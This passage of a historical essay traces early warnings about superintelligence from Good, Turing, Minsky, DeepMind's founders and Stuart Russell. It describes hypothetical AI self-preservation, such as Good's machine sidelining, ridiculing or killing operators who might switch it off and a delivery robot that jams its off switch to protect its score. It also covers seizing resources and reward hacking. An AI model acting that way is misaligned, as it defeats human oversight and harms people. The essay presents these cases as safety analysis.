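This is good evidence that Good had become pessimistic, although it all comes through Barrat. The New Statesman quotes the same lines but may well have taken them from his book. Barrat believed that the intelligence explosion would end badly and was glad to find that Good agreed. He is also careless about details, giving Good's birth year as 1915 where organism.earth's *Irving John Good* gives 9 December 1916. But he quotes Good's own written words, and a wrong birth year is little reason to doubt a quotation. Pendleton also remembered the change of mind before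 she found the document. Virginia Tech reissued the opening of Good's paper in March 2005 with "survival" still in it, but people do not usually rewrite a forty-year-old paper when they reprint it.

Barrat exaggerates, however, when he calls this a U-turn, because Good had been writing about the danger for nearly forty years. Good described the intelligence explosion at IBM in June 1959, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, before the 1962 talks to which Barrat dates the idea. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good said that the explosion might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Wiener made a similar point about purposes at around the same time.

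In the 1970 paper Good also explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. If anyone protested, it could have them ridiculed, and eventually imprisoned or executed. Wiener had worried that people would not realise in time that they should use the switch, but Good described a machine that would keep anyone who wanted to use the switch away from it. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians.

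In the same paper, Good imagined a world in which people had died out and unconscious machines carried on. He gave this world a value of zero, and preferred it to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery. In 1982 he suggested that since philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years, it might be best to build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it. This has the same difficulty as his proviso about docility, because people would need to trust the machine before they had its answer.

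Good had recognised the risk of extinction since 1959, and by 1998 he thought extinction was the more likely outcome. He had also given up on preventing it. Giving the machines the right aim takes time and care, and Good no longer expected competing countries to take either. The papers of 1959 and 1970 matter more than the biography in judging whether people in the field were worried, because he wrote them while working on the subject and other researchers could read them.

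### Turing and Minsky

Turing had said that he expected machines to take over before Good published anything on the subject. Around 1951 he gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and asked what would follow. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

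Slate Star Codex quotes most of this but attributes it to a different talk. Turing expected people to lose control, which is more than many of the researchers journalists interviewed in 2015 would have granted. But he was hardly giving a warning. He had just been teasing intellectuals about their fear of losing their jobs, and he did not call for precautions or say the machines would harm anyone.

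Marvin Minsky, who helped to found AI research at MIT, is usually credited with a more vivid example. Someone asks a very capable machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. The machine works out that more computing power would improve its chances, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build computers. It takes the materials and energy that people are using, not out of hostility but because it needs them and nobody told it to leave any. A harmless goal can therefore lead to disaster if the machine is capable enough and its instructions don't limit what it may use.

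Minsky may not have invented the *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, in which the machine converts the whole solar system into computers. The Alignment Forum's entry on it says only that the idea "possibly" comes from him, in slightly different words. In 1984, in his afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky warned that people who leave a machine to choose its own methods may find out too late that it has misinterpreted their goals. He mentioned "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw", both of which Wiener had used.

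Minsky then added Good's idea to Wiener's. The "ultimate risk", he wrote, would come when people designed programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more and more powerful. People would be tempted to do this partly out of laziness, because they would like a machine to work out what they want. He thought the slightest careless mistake in designing such powerful machines could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

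Later in life, Minsky said he found such disasters hard to take seriously because he was confident that people would test an AI thoroughly before using it. Such testing would help if the machine behaved the same way during the tests as afterwards. But a machine that could not seize the Earth's resources during its tests would just work on the proof, and the testers would have no reason to fail it.

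## DeepMind's founders: warnings given in small rooms and private contracts

Minsky trusted people to test a powerful machine thoroughly before using it, but Shane Legg expected them to be in more of a hurry. Legg is a New Zealander who trained in mathematics and wrote software, mostly for American AI companies, before starting a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. By then he had been warning about superintelligence for at least two years, though few people had heard him.

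### A thesis and a Halloween talk

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), is about machines that can learn to do well in almost any environment. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised. Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs infinite computing power, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it. Much of the thesis consists of such theorems, and the warning takes up the last three pages before the appendices.

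Legg first argued that the human brain is unlikely to be the most intelligent thing possible. Like Good, he pointed out how slow its parts are, but he also considered its size. A brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could use 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. He then went through several ways people might build an intelligent machine, such as finding a practical version of AIXI, simulating the brain or evolving programs by artificial selection. He claimed only that it was not obvious that they would all fail.

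He thought even a small probability was reason enough to prepare, because the consequences would be immense. He also expected preparation to be slow, since people had debated even principles as plain as racial equality for centuries. If they waited until intelligent machines seemed close, it would be "too late to thoroughly discuss and contemplate the issues involved".

Legg's argument required only a possibility that nobody could rule out, whereas Good said there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. A critic might answer, as Floridi did with his Four Horsemen, that nobody can rule out all sorts of disasters. Legg's survey of the possible routes was meant to meet that objection by showing that researchers were already working on each of them. A team at IBM, for example, had recently announced a simulation on the scale of a mouse's cortex, with 8 million neurons, running at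 a seventh of real speed.

But Legg was vague about what would go wrong. He mentioned "some kind of a nightmare scenario" without describing one. He also quoted Good on the intelligence explosion but left out the proviso about control. In his last paragraph, he discussed Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Legg thought this was perhaps too pessimistic, since power only "amplifies intention", but said a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power. A reader could easily take this as a warning about the machine's owners, whereas Wiener had feared harm that even the owners did not want.

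Nearly seven years before Sofge's article, Legg also reversed the *ignorance* reading. He wrote that people outside the field doubted machines could be intelligent because they believed "baseless myths", such as the idea that a machine can only do what its programmers programmed it to do. But he admitted that most researchers were very sceptical that they would see truly intelligent machines in their lifetimes, and that academics generally avoided the subject.

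He listed the speakers at a 2007 conference as a sign that this was changing. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation concerned with the safety of such machines, held the conference. One speaker was Rodney Brooks, who later dismissed such warnings as coming from outsiders. Speaking there does not show that Brooks was worried, and he may well have gone to disagree.

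Legg was more specific on 31 October 2009, when he spoke at Birkbeck College in London to a transhumanist group, whose members hope to use technology to overcome human limits. The announcement, *Machine super intelligence 31st October* (2009), advertised further discussion in a nearby pub. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that 50 people came and that the last of Legg's 43 slides was titled "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario".

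The slide began with three assumptions about the early 2020s. Desktop computers would reach a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ calculations a second. AI researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced deep belief networks, a type of neural network with many layers. Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Legg concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like designs for human-level AI, and that some would get results promising enough to earn them time on the largest supercomputers, which would be a thousand times as fast as the desktops. The problem was that there would still be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", a way to design a machine that stays safe for people however intelligent it becomes.

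An estimate in Legg's thesis helps show why the move to a supercomputer matters. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and its cells can fire about 100 times a second, which gives a crude estimate of 10¹⁶ operations a second. On that estimate, the desktop computer has a tenth of the brain's capacity and the supercomputer has a hundred times as much as the brain. A program that is not quite as clever as a person on the first machine might be far cleverer on the second, with no improvement to its design. This assumes that the program gets cleverer with more computing power and that the estimate is about right. Legg acknowledged that molecular neuroscientists tended to think the true figure was much higher. If it were a hundred times higher, the supercomputer would only just match one brain.

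Wood wrote that superintelligence "might suddenly come into being" in this way. Legg described it arriving suddenly, within about fifteen years, before anyone knew how to make it safe. That makes him a much better counterexample than Wiener or Good to Sofge's sentence about superintelligence "sneaking up" on researchers.

### "My number 1 risk for this century"

Legg also gave dates and probabilities for human-level AI. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported that Legg expected it between 2025 and 2028, and was 90 percent confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In 2011 he told the blogging site LessWrong that, if no global catastrophe halted progress, there was a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. His central date had hardly changed, but he now allowed more for a long delay. TIME reported in 2023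 that he had first arrived at 2028 more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

The interviewer then asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg said that it depended a lot on definitions. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* quotes him as saying that extinction would "probably occur" eventually and that technology would "likely play a part in this". But he distinguished extinction within a million years from extinction within about a year of human-level AI. For the second he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Both figures apply only if AI is done badly, so neither is his estimate of the overall chance that AI will kill everyone.

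He thought prolonged human suffering was quite unlikely, because if a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of people, he expected it to do so "pretty efficiently". When the interviewer asked how AI compared with other existential risks, he replied, "It's my number 1 risk for this century". He ranked an engineered disease a close second, though he said he knew little about that subject.

Legg was less sure than Good about the intelligence explosion. He suspected that the people who understood a human-level machine would scale it up first, and that it would probably improve itself only later. That self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", because extra computing power might add less and less intelligence. In terms of the earlier redesign example, he did not know whether ability or difficulty would grow faster.

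These answers are the clearest statement of existential risk by any practitioner discussed so far. They had been online for more than three years when Sofge's article appeared, and by then Legg was chief scientist of one of the world's leading AI companies.

### The sale to Google

Legg met Hassabis in 2009, while a postdoctoral researcher at University College London. Hassabis had been the world's second-best chess player of his age at 13, had designed video games and had recently taken a doctorate in neuroscience. Suleyman was a childhood friend of Hassabis. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis first mentioned the company in public in August 2010, at the Singularity Summit near San Francisco. He wanted to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who funded the conference and then put in £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. DeepMind aimed to "solve intelligence" and then use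 it to solve everything else.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Neither company mentioned an ethics board when announcing the sale. The public learned of the board through a leak to the technology news site The Information, which reported it in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014). A subheading in Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* read, "So we're good! Nothing to worry about here." Popular Science published Sofge's article a year later.

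Hodson reported in 2019 that the board was part of a larger arrangement. According to a person familiar with the sale, the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers. It gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that technology might be created. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions, so the account depends on Hodson's unnamed sources.

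If the account is right, the founders took the possibility of AGI seriously enough to negotiate over who would control it, at a time when most researchers thought it too remote to discuss. The contract is weaker evidence that they feared losing control of the AGI itself, because it also stopped Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally, which almost any founder would want. A board that included all three founders might protect DeepMind from Google, but it would be a weaker check on DeepMind itself.

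Accounts differ on how much the promised ethics board mattered in DeepMind's choice of Google. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that Google's offer was not the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the board, though he had not been privy to the details. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind based partly on extensive interviews with Hassabis, gives other reasons. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of it, Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis found that Mark Zuckerberg could not see why AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. The reviewer thinks Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could provide enough computing power, and reports that Suleyman was the founder keenest to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

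Hassabis had a different plan for safety. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build a safe superintelligence, Mallaby writes in a passage the review quotes. With only one team there would be no race, so nobody would need to cut corners. Hassabis liked to compare DeepMind to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He told Mallaby that DeepMind's first office was near the pedestrian crossing where Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

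The ethics board helped to end this hope. It met at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and the guests included Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. In Mallaby's account, Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis by backing a rival, OpenAI. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at DeepMind, was presumably referring to this meeting in his 2026 summary of the board's history, where the entry for 2015 reads "one informal meeting; then effectively abandoned" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*).

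### What the public heard

The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google several times who was on the board and what it discussed, and got one on-the-record answer in three years. Hassabis gave it in January 2016, at a press conference about AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a high-level player at Go. He said that the board was "progressing very well" and that its purpose for the moment was to educate its members. He added that there had not been "anything major yet" to announce, though the company might say more in future.

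If Kirsch is right, this was a generous description of a board that had met once. Hassabis also played down the danger, perhaps unintentionally, by making the board sound like a seminar that had not yet reached anything important. The journalists at the press conference had not heard him speak of a new Manhattan Project, which would have helped them understand why the company wanted such a board.

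When Suleyman spoke publicly about oversight, he said more about medicine. In May 2016 he promised that a separate panel for DeepMind's work with hospitals would be unpaid, independent and free to speak publicly, and said he was "really proud" of this. The panel's members were named publicly, and it met the following month. Starting there was reasonable, because DeepMind handled patients' records and these were an immediate concern, but it meant that the founders were most open about the work least related to superintelligence. That September Suleyman became interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI, an industry group that he said would complement the internal board, not replace it.

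All three founders signed a January 2015 open letter on making AI safe and beneficial, so their concern was public. But signing a letter shows little about how worried someone is. Legg, who had said the most, rarely spoke to journalists. NZEDGE, summarising a January 2017 Business Insider article by Sam Shead, describes him as an unknown entity who gave far fewer quotes than the other two founders. Shead used the 2011 LessWrong interview to show what Legg thought about the risks. Legg did discuss the risks with job applicants. He told TIME that he would bring up how soon AGI might arrive and what it might do, to see how they reacted, and that many people found it "completely bonkers".

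In the 2011 interview, Legg said awareness of the risk was too low, but he called raising it a possible "double edged sword" because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Hassabis's plan for a single team gave him a similar reason to avoid publicity, since loudly warning how powerful AGI would be could also encourage others to build it first. DeepMind had commercial reasons to be discreet too. Hodson reported in 2019 that the company was careful not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI, and that some of its researchers complained about the layers of approval they needed to publish their work.

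Keeping quiet did not prevent the race. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recounted an early conversation in which Musk told Hassabis that his own project was the most important in the world, because people could go to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that if his AI wanted to follow them there, it would build its own rocket. After a long silence, Musk said that he wanted to do AI too, and he later tried to buy DeepMind. Mallaby was telling the story to amuse an audience, so the exact words may not be reliable, and Musk had other sources for his fears. But if the conversation went roughly like this, Musk, the best-known outsider in the dispute, was warned by someone building AI before he warned anyone else. Critics then dismissed him by saying that people who built AI were not worried.

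Despite their secrecy, the founders still count as evidence against the *none* reading, which concerns what researchers thought rather than how often they said it. The secrecy helps explain why journalists missed them. A reporter looking for worried researchers in 2015 could have found Legg's interview on a specialist website, but would probably have asked DeepMind first and learned very little.

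### Were they sincere?

A sceptic can object that people who really feared extinction from AI would not build it. On this view, the founders were either insincere or advertising, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful also promotes its power. If so, their warnings show only what was good for business and can't serve as counterexamples to anything.

The theory that DeepMind's founders warned about AI to advertise their company fits the early record badly. Legg wrote his thesis two years before the company existed. He gave his most alarming talk to only 50 people, and the founders' most elaborate precaution was in a contract that stayed secret for about five years. DeepMind also tried to avoid frightening the public, which is hard to explain if fear was good for sales.

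The founders may have had a commercial motive for their warnings, though this theory works poorly for Thiel, the largest early investor. They needed only a few rich investors and some very good researchers, and many of the people who might fund or join an AGI company in 2010 were at the same small meetings. Legg was already thinking about how to organise such a company by August 2009, so he wasn't a wholly disinterested speaker that October. Tallinn later strongly supported the ethics board, and a founder with no interest in safety might have appealed to him less. But someone trying to please Thiel had little reason to dwell on extinction. Hodson reports that Thiel's greatest fear in 2009 was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, and Mallaby says that Hassabis won his attention by talking about the bishop and the knight in chess.

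The charge of insincerity has a different answer, in a blog post Legg wrote before DeepMind existed. In the post, quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he wrote that the Singularity Institute seemed to think only one centrally coordinated effort, working towards a provably correct design, could produce a safe machine. He compared this to betting on a single "highly constrained" horse and thought it would almost certainly fail. He proposed instead an organisation that would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

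In 2011 he explained why safety could not come first. He called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work. He thought they could usefully study some theoretical questions, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of the machine.

This is a coherent reason for building something one fears, and many people who work on dangerous technologies have a similar one. But Legg's plan depended on timing. Researchers had to notice when a team was making serious progress, then turn to safety before the machine became dangerous. In his own Halloween scenario, promising results led straight to a bigger computer. The leading team also needed time to spare, which DeepMind lost when its success encouraged others to compete. Mallaby found that every early AI company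 began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity. If each founder reasons that it is better for a careful company to get there first, their companies end up racing each other.

The founders' reply may have been wrong, but they could still have sincerely believed in the danger, and that belief would count against the outsider claim. Legg's record from 2008 to 2011 is good evidence that he believed in it. The evidence for Hassabis and Suleyman before 2017 is thinner, because more of it comes from later accounts and from a contract with several purposes.

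### Legg and Hassabis in 2025 and 2026

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports an interview in which Legg again gave a 50 percent chance by 2028, this time for "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that most people typically do. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* dates the interview to December 2025. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. His 2009 and 2011 forecasts were for "human-level" AI, a term he had himself called rather vague. If he meant minimal AGI then, his date has not moved, but if he meant full AGI, it has slipped by several years.

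Legg is more hopeful about safety than he was at Birkbeck. In 2023, when he led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety, he told TIME that he and others had a 70 percent chance of knowing by 2028 how to make powerful AI behave as its creators intend. If the remaining 30 percent were independent of when AGI arrives, there would be about a 15 percent chance of having AGI in 2028 without knowing how to control it. But progress on safety and the arrival of AGI are probably connected, since Legg thinks people learn to make such machines safe partly by building them. His prediction that there would be no workable theory by the early 2020s was correct, by his own account.

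Hassabis now says more in public than he did in 2016. He told Milmo (2023), in *Hope or horror?*, that he was not in the "pessimistic" camp, although that May he had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In an interview published in June 2026, he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that DeepMind's original plan had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps". In an essay the same year, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he wrote that people would need robust safeguards to keep control of "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems". He proposed an American standards body that would test the most advanced models, at first by voluntary agreement, and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if necessary.

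Mowshowitz thought the proposal was a good start but complained that Hassabis would not name the dangers. Hassabis wrote only that experts disagree, so a reader who did not know what they disagree about might think he was worried about jobs. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), objected that the experts disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5 percent or at least 50 percent.

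The safeguards of 2014 are mostly gone. According to Kirsch's summary, Google adopted principles in 2018 that excluded weapons and surveillance, dropped those exclusions in 2025 and signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2026. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had campaigned inside the company against an unrestricted military deal, resigned and explained his reasons in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Hassabis maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles". By then he had stopped trying to bind Google by contract and hoped to build trust with its leaders instead. "Safety isn't about governance structures", he said. Kirsch quoted the remark alongside a list of the structures that had failed.

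## Stuart Russell, 2014 to 2016: the danger of a badly specified objective

Stuart Russell had no AI company to promote, so nobody could plausibly accuse him of advertising a product, as a sceptic might accuse DeepMind's founders. He was a professor of computer science at Berkeley and had published more than 200 papers. He and Peter Norvig, who by 2015 was head of research at Google, had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the book from which a large part of the field had learned the subject. Unlike Legg, Russell also talked readily to journalists.

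Russell met Sofge's test for a genuine researcher, which was whether someone struggles to make systems function. He had been writing game-playing programs since he was at school. A critic could still have called him the wrong kind of expert. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) said he was proudest of his work from the late 1980s and early 1990s on how a machine with limited time and memory should choose which computations to run. He had not pioneered deep learning, as LeCun and Bengio had, and he doubted that learning from a blank slate could explain intelligence. But his argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is a neural network.

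The first edition of Russell's textbook came out in late 1994, with a section called "What if we do succeed?" Russell told Quanta Magazine, in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, that he wrote the section because people in AI were not really thinking about the question. In his lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he compares them to characters in David Lodge's novel *Small World*. In the novel, someone asks a panel of literary theorists who all disagree, "What if you were right?", and none of them has considered the question.

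In 1994 Russell's concern was more a question than a warning. He recalled in 2017 that he could see there was an issue of control, because a gorilla might well regret that its ancestors had produced humans. But he did not yet understand exactly why people would fail to control machines they had designed themselves. He had part of an answer by 2010, when the third edition of his textbook described a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up repeatedly.

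Russell raised the question with his colleagues again in 2013, at a panel he organised for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The panellists included Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, Russell wrote that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last".

### The article with Hawking

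On 1 May 2014 The Independent published almost the same sentence in *Stephen Hawking*, an article Russell had written with Hawking and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, although the headline named only Hawking. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Russell had used these words the year before, so they were probably his.

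The four authors began with the film *Transcendence* and asked readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and that AI might later bring both great wealth and great disruption to the economy. Looking further ahead, they knew of no physical law that stops particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does. They cited Good's argument that such machines could keep improving their own design, and imagined them outsmarting financial markets, manipulating leaders and inventing weapons that people cannot understand. In the short term, they wrote, the effect of AI depends on who controls it, but in the long term it depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".

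They then asked what people would do if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would reply, "OK, call us when you get here", but they thought people were treating AI more or less this way. They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes. One was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Moss (2014) notes that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on its advisory board. The credits printed under the article did not mention this.

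The article is clearer about why the question matters than about what would go wrong. It gives no reason why people might be unable to control a machine they have built. The comparison with aliens makes this worse, because aliens would arrive with purposes of their own, and a reader could easily conclude that Russell and his co-authors expected machines to turn hostile. Russell later acknowledged that the comparison is inexact, since people would not be designing the aliens.

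### Moonshine

Russell gave the missing reason that November on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on each other's essays. In *The Myth Of AI*, the essay that started the discussion, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that fear of superintelligence was a religious story attached to a useful set of techniques. He asked readers to imagine small, cheap drones that fly around killing people. He argued that it hardly matters whether terrorists, teenagers or an AI program sends them out, because the drones do the harm and society has to find a way to control them.

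Lanier's point is sound for drones, because everyone can see that a killer drone is dangerous. It is weaker when a machine acts through systems that people have connected for other reasons. In his reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", Russell mentioned a machine with access to the internet, billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. He also wrote in his lecture slides that an internet connection is enough to affect humanity, since people do so with words.

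Russell's title referred to Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. Rodney Brooks, another participant in the discussion, had suggested that centuries might pass between an expert calling something impossible and the discovery that proves him wrong, and Russell answered that it can take only hours.

The story is a single case of a leading expert being confidently wrong, which makes it useful evidence for a modest conclusion. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) used it to argue only that few people could be very confident that the chance of success was negligible. They compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down.

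The story of Rutherford and Szilard is much weaker as evidence about speed. Less than a day separated Rutherford's denial from Szilard's idea, but Szilard did not demonstrate the fission reaction that a chain reaction needed until 3 March 1939, five and a half years later, and the bombing of Hiroshima came more than six years after that. Russell himself said in 2017 that he did not think the same thing could happen with AI, "because we need more than one breakthrough", whereas Szilard's idea was arguably the key one. In 2015 he had told Quanta Magazine that two or three large problems remained, such as getting a machine to plan with abstract steps like "unlock the door" instead of individual movements. He was not sure that any major obstacle to human-level AI would be left once those were solved. He also thought that five or six years' notice of superintelligence would not be enough to solve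 the control problem.

If Rutherford, the greatest nuclear physicist of his day, could be so wrong about nuclear energy, then eminence in AI does not show that someone, including Russell, is right about its future. In his 2017 account, Russell credits the novelist H. G. Wells with first describing atomic bombs, in 1914. Wells got the physics wrong and imagined bombs that exploded for weeks, but he saw the danger that Rutherford later denied. The chemist Frederick Soddy, who worked in the field, also saw the danger and tried to get people to think about it early. Whether someone worked in the field therefore did not show whether they were right about the danger.

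Russell wrote on Edge that the analogy did not prove AI would be the end of the world. He also found many arguments for the danger unconvincing, especially those that relied on Moore's law or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. He wanted readers to consider an argument about objectives instead.

### What the objective leaves out

AI researchers commonly describe an intelligent machine as one that maximises expected utility. A utility function, or objective function, gives each possible outcome a number, and the machine takes the action that it calculates will make that number highest on average, allowing for uncertainty. Most research concerned how to do this better, while the function came from whoever was using the machine. In his 2015 essay for Edge, Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". He complained that researchers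 would call a machine's decisions great and say only the utility function was wrong, as if that were not the AI system's fault.

His central claim is mathematical. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables but the objective includes only *k* of them, a machine that maximises the objective will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be terrible for them even though the machine did exactly what they asked.

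Russell wrote "often" because this does not always happen. If some omitted thing has no connection with the score, the machine has no reason to change it. But if giving up some of it would raise the score, the machine will give up all of it for even the smallest gain, because the score gives it no value. *Edge instantiation*, an online article that credits the observation to Russell, describes a machine that maximises the number of smiling faces. It would make each face as tiny as possible to make room for more.

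In an invented example, a company builds a delivery robot and scores it 10*v* for travelling at speed *v*. People living on its route also care about noise and accidents, which get worse with the square of the speed, so its value to them is 10*v* − 3*v*². If its top speed is 5, the robot travels at 5 and scores 50, but its value to these people is 50 − 75 = −25, and they would be better off if it didn't run at all. The best speed for them is about 1.7, which would be worth about 8.3.

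The robot's top speed also shows what happens as a machine becomes more capable while its objective stays the same.

| Top speed | Speed it chooses | Its score | Worth to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | −8 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | −25 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | −200 |

With a top speed of 2, the robot gets close to the best possible result, and its owners would reasonably think they had given it a good objective. Each further improvement raises its score by the same amount as before, but the value to people falls faster and faster. Experience with weak machines can therefore be misleading, which is a problem for anyone who, like Minsky, relied on testing.

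Some mistakes in an objective are less dangerous. Suppose the designers remember the noise and accidents but underestimate them, and score the robot by 10*v* − 2*v*². It then chooses a speed of 2.5, which is worth 6.25 to people, and it stays at 2.5 even if its top speed is 10. In this example, getting a weight somewhat wrong does little harm, while the harm from leaving something out grows as the machine improves. This may not hold for real objectives with thousands of variables. Russell wrote in 2015 that nobody yet understood how much the harm from small errors increases as machines become more capable.

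Russell gave two reasons why a highly capable machine with a badly specified objective could threaten humanity, even though a delivery robot could not. First, a machine connected to most of the world's information and infrastructure could do something irreversible before anyone corrected its objective. Second, it would try to keep itself running and to acquire money, computers and materials, because these help with almost any task. He credited the second point to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014.

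The delivery robot also illustrates the second step. Suppose it works a ten-hour shift at 50 points an hour, and there is a one in ten chance that someone will switch it off halfway through. Its expected score is 475 points. If it can spend six minutes jamming the switch, it loses 5 points of working time but is then certain to score 495. A machine that maximises its score will therefore jam the switch, even if it has no fear of death.

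But it will do so only if it can represent the switch in its plans and reach it. Samuel's checkers program could do neither. Russell made a similar point to Quanta Magazine about DeepMind's DQN, which had learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. A person could raise the score by tampering with the console, but DQN could not, because it acted only inside the game and had no robot arm. The danger he described would grow as people gave machines more to do in the real world.

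### A will of its own

Steven Pinker took part in the same discussion on Edge and objected that fears of AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He asked why robots would want to depose their masters, even if they were superhumanly intelligent. In a passage quoted in the introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he attributed despots and serial killers to circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate, and argued that nobody has to build those circuits into a machine. Samuel had told Wiener something similar in 1960, but Pinker also explained where the human will to dominate comes from and why a machine could be intelligent without it.

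Pinker is probably right about that, and Russell did not dispute it. In his slides, Russell listed "spontaneous malevolence" among the misconceptions about AI and commented that one need assume "only competent decision making". The delivery robot has no alpha-male psychology and still makes everyone worse off. It jams its off switch because a switched-off robot delivers nothing. Pinker's objection is a good one against the films and some of the people who gave warnings, but not against an argument in which the machine's only goal is the one people gave it.

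In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper from Russell's group, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues compared machines with employees. Employers have long had trouble designing pay so that employees do what the firm needs, because employees have their own desires. The researchers wrote that a machine has no such desires, and that it is misaligned only because it doesn't know what people want and people can't write it down. If people could, they would program it in.

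Some of Russell's allies claimed more than he did. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) answered Pinker that the worry was that killing everyone would be the most effective way to satisfy "almost any possible goal function", not that AIs would want to do it. That claim is hard to establish because it covers modest goals as well as unlimited ones. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark were more careful. They wrote that researchers still had to work out under what conditions acquiring resources is a machine's best strategy, and suggested studying goals of limited scope.

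Understanding what people want does not change what a machine maximises. This answers a better objection, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely understand that people did not want it to. The machine might understand this and take over anyway, just as a tobacco company may know that its customers would like to live longer and still sell them cigarettes. The delivery robot could predict every complaint about its speed and still go at 5, because complaints are not in its score. The objection does suggest a solution, though, because if a machine can learn what people want, its designers could try to make that its objective.

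### Machines that learn what people want

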